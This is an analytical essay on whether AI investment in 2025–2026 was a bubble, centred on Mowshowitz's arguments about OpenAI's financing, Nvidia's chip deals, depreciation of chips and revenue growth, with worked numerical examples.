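On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government, a much stronger guarantor than Nvidia, could backstop AI financing. According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she told a Wall Street Journal conference that a "backstop" would lower the cost of financing and let companies borrow more against each dollar of their own money. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered, "Exactly." She later said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that she had meant that government and industry should build industrial capacity together.

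A federal guarantee would make loans cheaper because the government would repay lenders if OpenAI could not. Shareholders would keep any profits from the data centers, while taxpayers would bear much of any loss. In *AI #141*, Mowshowitz called this "privatizing gains and socializing losses". He listened to the recording and rejected the claim that critics had taken Friar out of context. But he could not blame OpenAI for wanting cheaper loans, and was "kind of in awe" that it had asked so openly.

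OpenAI and the government both backed away from the idea of government guarantees within two days. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI neither had nor wanted such guarantees for its data centers. The next day, administration officials told Bloomberg Law that the idea was not being considered (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

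Some senators were not reassured and, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, sought a promise that the administration would not use taxpayers' money to prop up OpenAI. In a January letter to Altman, Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also asked the government in October to extend a tax credit for semiconductors to the wider AI supply chain. Altman's denial covered guarantees for data centers but did not rule out this kind of help.

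Mowshowitz didn't think an OpenAI bankruptcy would necessarily justify a rescue. If OpenAI lost to Anthropic, Google or another rival, he expected other companies to take over its purchases with little wider damage. He thought a collapse of the whole AI boom would be a serious problem for the world economy, but mostly because people would discover they were poorer than they had believed. He expected Nvidia and the largest technology companies to survive.

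### AI's share of economic growth

The damage from a collapse would depend partly on how much of the economy's growth came from AI. In *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework*, his roundup from the week of the Nvidia announcement, Mowshowitz wrote that "essentially all net economic growth is now AI". By one widely repeated calculation, AI-related spending accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025.

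Such figures can mislead because gross domestic product counts only what a country produces. Statisticians count data-center spending as investment but subtract imports, and American data centers use a lot of imported equipment. If spending on data centers rises by $100 billion and $60 billion of that goes to foreign suppliers, it adds only $40 billion to domestic production. If the full $100 billion appeared to account for 92% of growth, the correct share would be about 37%.

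The true share depends on how much of the equipment is imported, but any substantial amount makes "essentially all" too high. Mowshowitz later made a more modest guess that AI was adding between half a percentage point and one percentage point to growth, which would be a quarter to half of the total in an economy growing by 2% a year. Even a corrected share doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Some of the money and workers would have gone into other projects, although people who feel richer because their AI stocks have risen may spend more on other things.

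### The deal and the spending in 2026

Mowshowitz was right to warn that Nvidia's deal with OpenAI was unfinished. In December 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the companies still had no definitive agreement, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed*. Nvidia said in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" it would complete the investment. Kress also said the deal was not included in the roughly $500 billion of demand Nvidia had forecast for its newest systems in 2025 and 2026. This weakens the charge that Nvidia needed to finance OpenAI to meet its sales forecasts, although OpenAI was still buying Nvidia's computing power indirectly through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

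Early in 2026, Huang told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion in the September plan was "never a commitment", according to Quartz. He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount, and Nvidia would proceed one step at a time. He still promised to join OpenAI's current funding round with what would probably be Nvidia's largest investment ever. Deciding on each investment separately limited Nvidia's risk and left OpenAI less certain of its funding.

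Oracle showed how the building program could strain a company with less cash. It planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026, about half from shares and similar securities and the rest from bonds. Its share price had fallen by half from the previous year's peak, and investors doubted whether OpenAI could pay for the capacity it had ordered. Analysts at Jefferies did not expect Oracle's free cash flow to turn positive until its 2029 fiscal year.

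By July, a paper featured on David Rosenthal's blog, DSHR (2026), said circular financing was already collapsing. It argued that open-source models had caught up with the best proprietary ones while the cost of running models fell toward zero, so training large models no longer gave a company lasting protection from competitors. If that is right, OpenAI will struggle to charge customers enough to pay for its chips, and investors and lenders will have to keep covering the difference.

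## Was AI a bubble?

By October 2025, so many people were calling AI a bubble that Mowshowitz wrote a post about it, titled "Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble". He noticed that few of them were betting on a fall in the market. His answer was yes, perhaps or no, depending on how "bubble" is defined.

### Three meanings of "bubble"

Mowshowitz considered three senses of "bubble." People often use the word for anything whose price has fallen, which he found uninteresting because nearly every price falls at some point. A stricter test was whether the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, would drop 20% and stay down for six months. He put the chance of that happening within the next few years at about 25%. He said AI was not a bubble in the strictest sense, that of the dot-com boom, when investors paid prices far above any plausible net present value.

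Mowshowitz's 25% forecast implies that AI added little to the ordinary risk of owning shares. He wrote that the wider market had suffered such a decline about five times in 50 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any three-year period is about 27%. The Nasdaq usually swings more than the wider market, so its ordinary risk should be higher.

Smith (2025), in *America's future could hinge on whether AI slightly disappoints*, sorted bubbles by cause. In a speculative bubble, buyers know an asset is overpriced but expect to sell before the crash. In an extrapolative bubble, they see a rising price and wrongly assume something real is behind it. Smith thought an AI crash would more likely come from an honest mistake about the technology's value, a case Amazon founder Jeff Bezos calls an "industrial bubble". For such a crash to happen, Smith argued, AI would only have to "mildly disappoint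 the most ardent optimists".

Mowshowitz thought Smith was wrong to focus on the most ardent optimists. They will buy at any price, and the market almost always values AI far below what they think it is worth. Shares fall when AI does worse than the market expects. Suppose the optimists expect AI companies to earn $1 trillion a year and the market expects $300 billion. Earnings of $500 billion would disappoint the optimists but still push prices up.

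Smith (2025) made a stronger argument about debt. *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about* described how American railroad companies defaulted on their loans in 1873 and set off a banking crisis, although the country kept adding track. Much of the railroads' value came later, from businesses such as the Sears catalog, which began to change retailing only in 1888. A railroad could be worth more than it cost and still bankrupt its owner if the loans came due before that value arrived. Mowshowitz's strictest definition does not cover this danger, because a positive net present value does not guarantee that a borrower will have cash when a payment is due.

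### How a fair price can be likely to fall

A share can be fairly priced and still likely to fall. If it has a 10% chance of being worth $550 and a 90% chance of being worth $50, its fair price before discounting is $55 + $45 = $100. Mowshowitz argued in general terms that if there is a chance AI will be far more important than the market expects, and the market is at all efficient, there must also be a large risk of a fall. Without that risk, AI investments would be a bargain, and buyers would already have bid up their prices.

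He therefore thought that anyone who confidently ruled out a crash was claiming that the market badly underpriced AI. A crash could come from a political movement against AI, a war over Taiwan or a loss of faith in AI companies' profits. It could also come from a mistake by investors, as in January 2025, when AI shares fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Mowshowitz thought this news should have raised share prices if it affected them at all.

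The same reasoning makes it hard to test his claim that prices were fair. If the real chance of the $550 outcome was only 2%, the fair price was $60, and investors who paid $100 overpaid by two-thirds. But the share would then fall to $50 in 98% of cases instead of 90%. Because a crash would be very likely either way, it would be almost no evidence of whether the price had been reasonable. The companies' earnings and the value of their equipment are better evidence.

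### Revenue and valuations

The journalist Derek Thompson argued both sides within two weeks. In *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (2025), he interviewed the investor Paul Kedrosky and concluded that the numbers made no sense. The startup Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion without releasing a product. In *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (2025), he cited the analyst Azeem Azhar's estimate that data-center spending was $400 billion a year and AI revenue was $60 billion. Spending was six to seven times revenue, compared with about four times in the telecommunications boom and twice for the railroads of the 1870s.

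Mowshowitz accepted that the gap was large but expected revenue growth to close it. He endorsed Thompson's reply that AI companies needed to grow 100% to 200% a year and had so far grown faster. After two years, $60 billion in revenue would become $240 billion at 100% growth and $540 billion at 200%, and only the higher figure exceeds what companies were already spending on data centers in 2025. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was giving investors cautious projections because nobody would believe its real ones. His baseline expectation was that OpenAI and Anthropic would "blow the projections out of the water".

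Mowshowitz's confidence came partly from his own use of AI. He counted at least six uses, including taxes, medical help and coding, that were each worth $1,800 to him. But he writes about AI for a living, so his experience may not be typical. Thompson cited a Wall Street Journal figure that American consumers were spending about $12 billion a year on AI services, which is roughly $45 per adult. Many people were using free versions, and it was unclear how many of them would ever pay.

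A commentator named Vinay put the forward price-to-earnings ratio at 28, with growth of around 20% a year, and Mowshowitz responded that he did not find that frightening. If profits grow by 20% a year for five years, a share bought at 28 times profit will have cost about 11 times the annual profit by then. Goldman Sachs strategist Peter Oppenheimer, quoted on Slashdot's *There's No 'AI Bubble', Says Yahoo Finance Executive Editor* (2025), similarly called valuations high but generally below the levels typical of a bubble's peak.

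Mowshowitz added that heavy capital spending, if anything, makes current profits look too low. That is true of the companies buying chips but not of the industry as a whole. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips from Nvidia and depreciates them over five years, its profit falls by $2 billion in the first year. Nvidia, at a 50% margin, immediately records a $5 billion profit. Their combined profit rises by $3 billion before anyone has paid to use the chips. If the cloud company then stops buying, Nvidia earns no more profit from it, but the $2 billion annual charge continues for four more years. A moderate price-to-earnings ratio is therefore less reassuring during a spending boom than in an ordinary year.

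### How long chips stay valuable

According to Thompson, large technology companies typically spread the cost of AI chips over five years, while most analysts expected them to replace their most advanced chips every two or three. The Economist calculated that a three-year schedule would cut the combined value of five large companies by $780 billion, and a two-year schedule by $1.6 trillion. Those losses are about 6% and 13% of the companies' value, which is painful but far smaller than the crash of 2000. A new schedule would also change reported profits but not the cash the companies had spent, and the calculation multiplies those profits by a fixed ratio, which Mowshowitz had warned against in the argument over Nvidia.

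The more important question is how much old chips will earn. Mowshowitz argued that an owner will keep running an old chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run, however good the new ones are. In October 2025, AI labs were scrambling for chips, and rental prices had recently risen even for older models. He also thought critics misunderstood Nvidia's move to annual releases, because selling an intermediate chip in 2026 does not make the 2027 chip arrive any sooner.

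Nvidia's chief executive had joked that customers would soon be unable to give away Hoppers, an earlier generation of its chips. Mowshowitz called the remark silly. He saw two ways Hoppers could be nearly worthless by 2028 and found both implausible. Better chips could become so plentiful that only electricity limited the supply of computing power, in which case, he wrote, people should worry about a singularity, meaning runaway progress in AI, rather than depreciation. Or AI could turn out to have few uses, leaving the world with computing power it did not need.

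This is a good reply to anyone who says the chips will be worthless, but Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, made a weaker claim, that AI companies were overstating how long their Nvidia chips would stay relevant. When defenders of longer depreciation schedules pointed out that customers had fully booked chips more than three years old, he answered, "Just because something is used doesn't mean it is profitable." Airlines keep old planes for the holiday rush and make little money on them. Suppose a company pays $40,000 for a chip, expecting it to earn $10,000 a year for five years after running costs. If the chip earns only $3,000 in each of the last two years, it brings in $36,000 in total, less than its price, even though it was in use the whole time.

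Rising rental prices are a better answer to Burry than full bookings, because higher rents increase the return on chips that owners have already bought. But those prices reflect a shortage in one autumn, and Burry was worried about later years.

Mowshowitz's two possibilities also leave out a shortage of electricity. For example, a data center that cannot get more power might have old chips that earn $10 million a year. New chips drawing the same power would earn $30 million a year and cost $12 million a year over their useful lives. The owner would gain $8 million a year by replacing the old chips, even though customers still want them. Someone with spare power might buy the old chips, so they would still be worth something, but perhaps much less than their value in the owner's accounts.

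In November, Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater raised the further possibility that AI chips could help engineers invent better chips that make the current ones obsolete (Business Insider, *Bridgewater's Greg Jensen echoes Michael Burry on Nvidia's AI chips*, 2025). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had written that he had seen nobody predict a dramatic acceleration in chip progress, and that such an acceleration would be a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. He has more reason than most investors to take Jensen's idea seriously, because he expects AI to become good at this kind of research.

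*AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry's Fears* (Bryant, 2025) pointed out that even if chips last five years, that is short compared with the life of earlier infrastructure. Railroads and fiber-optic cables stayed useful long after their builders went bankrupt. Kedrosky estimated that chips make up about 60% of the cost of a data center for the biggest companies. If demand arrived ten years late, the buildings and power connections would still be useful, but most of the original investment would be gone.

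### The companies he expected to lose

Mowshowitz expected AI companies to do badly as investments if OpenAI and other frontier labs could easily replace their products. He thought calling this an AI bubble was misleading, since the money would go to other AI companies. He was also reluctant to bet against these companies as a group, because a single success could outweigh many failures. If 99 of 100 equal investments become worthless and the last one grows to 150 times its original value, the group gains 50%. Similarly, someone who bought a broad set of technology stocks at the dot-com peak would have owned Amazon.

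That caution weakens another of his arguments. He asked whether the people calling AI a bubble were "short the market", meaning whether they had bet on prices falling. A person can think prices are too high and still avoid such a bet for the same reason Mowshowitz gave.

Mowshowitz was happier with the frontier labs and with the suppliers of "picks and shovels", such as chipmakers, although he no longer considered their shares "free money". Burry was attacking this group. *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* (Dubach, 2025) summarizes his case as the claim that Nvidia resembles Cisco in 2000. Cisco sold the network equipment on which the internet ran, and its shares lost more than 80% of their value even though the business remained successful. But investors had been paying over 100 times Cisco's expected profit, so its shares could collapse without a collapse in its business. Nvidia traded at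 28 times profit, so a fall of that size would also require its profits to shrink, which might happen if its customers cut their spending.

### Weak arguments as evidence

A commentator named Charles told Mowshowitz that the arguments for a bubble were so bad that he had invested more in AI, borrowing so that his holdings came to 1.4 times his own money. Mowshowitz refused to borrow but mostly agreed with the reasoning. He thought that so much talk of a bubble, backed by such weak arguments, should make people consider one less likely.

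A reader objected that every popular idea, right or wrong, attracts bad arguments. Suppose the chance of a bubble is 25%, and weak arguments for one would circulate widely in 90% of cases with a bubble and 95% of cases without. Hearing them then lowers the chance to 24%. Weak arguments would be much stronger evidence against a bubble if someone had searched for the best case for one and found that weak too.

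Another reader thought Mowshowitz had missed the best argument for a bubble, which is based on how similar market booms have ended rather than on the details of AI. This reader was undecided, because investors also seemed to underestimate how important advanced AI could be. The replies also included a challenge to Mowshowitz's remark that nothing bearish had happened in the month when opinion turned. Between August 29 and October 15, shares in IREN, a Bitcoin miner moving into AI data centers, rose 157%, and shares in the data-center company Applied Digital rose 136%. Price rises that fast are a sensible reason to worry about a bubble even when all the business news is good.

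The best example of a weak argument that reached a large audience is an August 2025 report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which claimed that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Technology shares fell that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, noted that the report attributed the failures less to the technology than to other causes. Mowshowitz dismissed the report in *Reports of AI not progressing or offering mundane utility* as "not a great study".

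Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who examined the report, found that 60% of the organizations had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into regular use. Most of the other 95% had therefore never run a pilot, and about a quarter of the organizations that ran one succeeded. To count as a success, a tool needed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months. The report's four authors were working on the type of AI product that it recommended.

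The 5% appears to come from 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. With three successes out of 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. Wiblin's higher figure also rests on a small sample, since a quarter of the companies that ran pilots is two or three out of about ten. The confusion came from the report as well as from journalists, because its summary said that only 5% of pilots were producing significant value.

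Mowshowitz also made a mistake with these numbers. According to the report, tools built inside a company failed twice as often as those bought from outside. He inferred that bought tools must succeed more than half the time, apparently by halving the 95% failure rate. But the comparison used a different measure, the share of tools that companies put into use (67% of bought tools and 33% of internal ones), so it could not be combined with the 95%. His low opinion of the report was still correct, but the report's flaws don't show whether AI shares were too expensive.

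### The predictions in 2026

Rapid revenue growth changed some minds. Thompson (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, wrote in March that the evidence for a bubble had become both much stronger and much weaker. Forecasts of AI spending for the year had passed $700 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic had added billions of dollars of revenue in a few weeks. The growing use of AI agents was also making Thompson doubt his earlier belief in a bubble.

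By July, the two companies' combined annualized revenue had reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who are forecasters with strong track records, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. If OpenAI accounted for no more than half of the July total, Anthropic had caught up with it, though Anthropic's figure looks larger because it counts sales through partners in full. Mowshowitz's revenue forecast did well against these figures.

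OpenAI's growth then appeared to stall. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). OpenAI said it was still growing rapidly. If revenue had been growing fast enough to triple in a year, it would have risen from $50 billion to about $60 billion in those two months. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but customers had been questioning the cost of AI since at least May, when *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era* (Thompson, 2026) described a "cost panic".

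In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). A year of such losses would come to nearly $44 billion, most of the $50 billion a year that Mowshowitz thought OpenAI could raise by selling shares. Investors were still relying on future profits, though the losses do not prove that OpenAI's shares were overpriced, since it was spending heavily on future growth.

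Mowshowitz gave a 25% chance of a lasting 20% fall in the Nasdaq over a few years, so a calm 2026 could not confirm his forecast. Even the final result will be weak evidence. Compared with a rival forecast of 50%, his will be favored by only three to two if there is no such fall, and the rival's by two to one if there is. He expected to buy more shares if the market fell, because he thought most declines would not mean that AI had slowed down.
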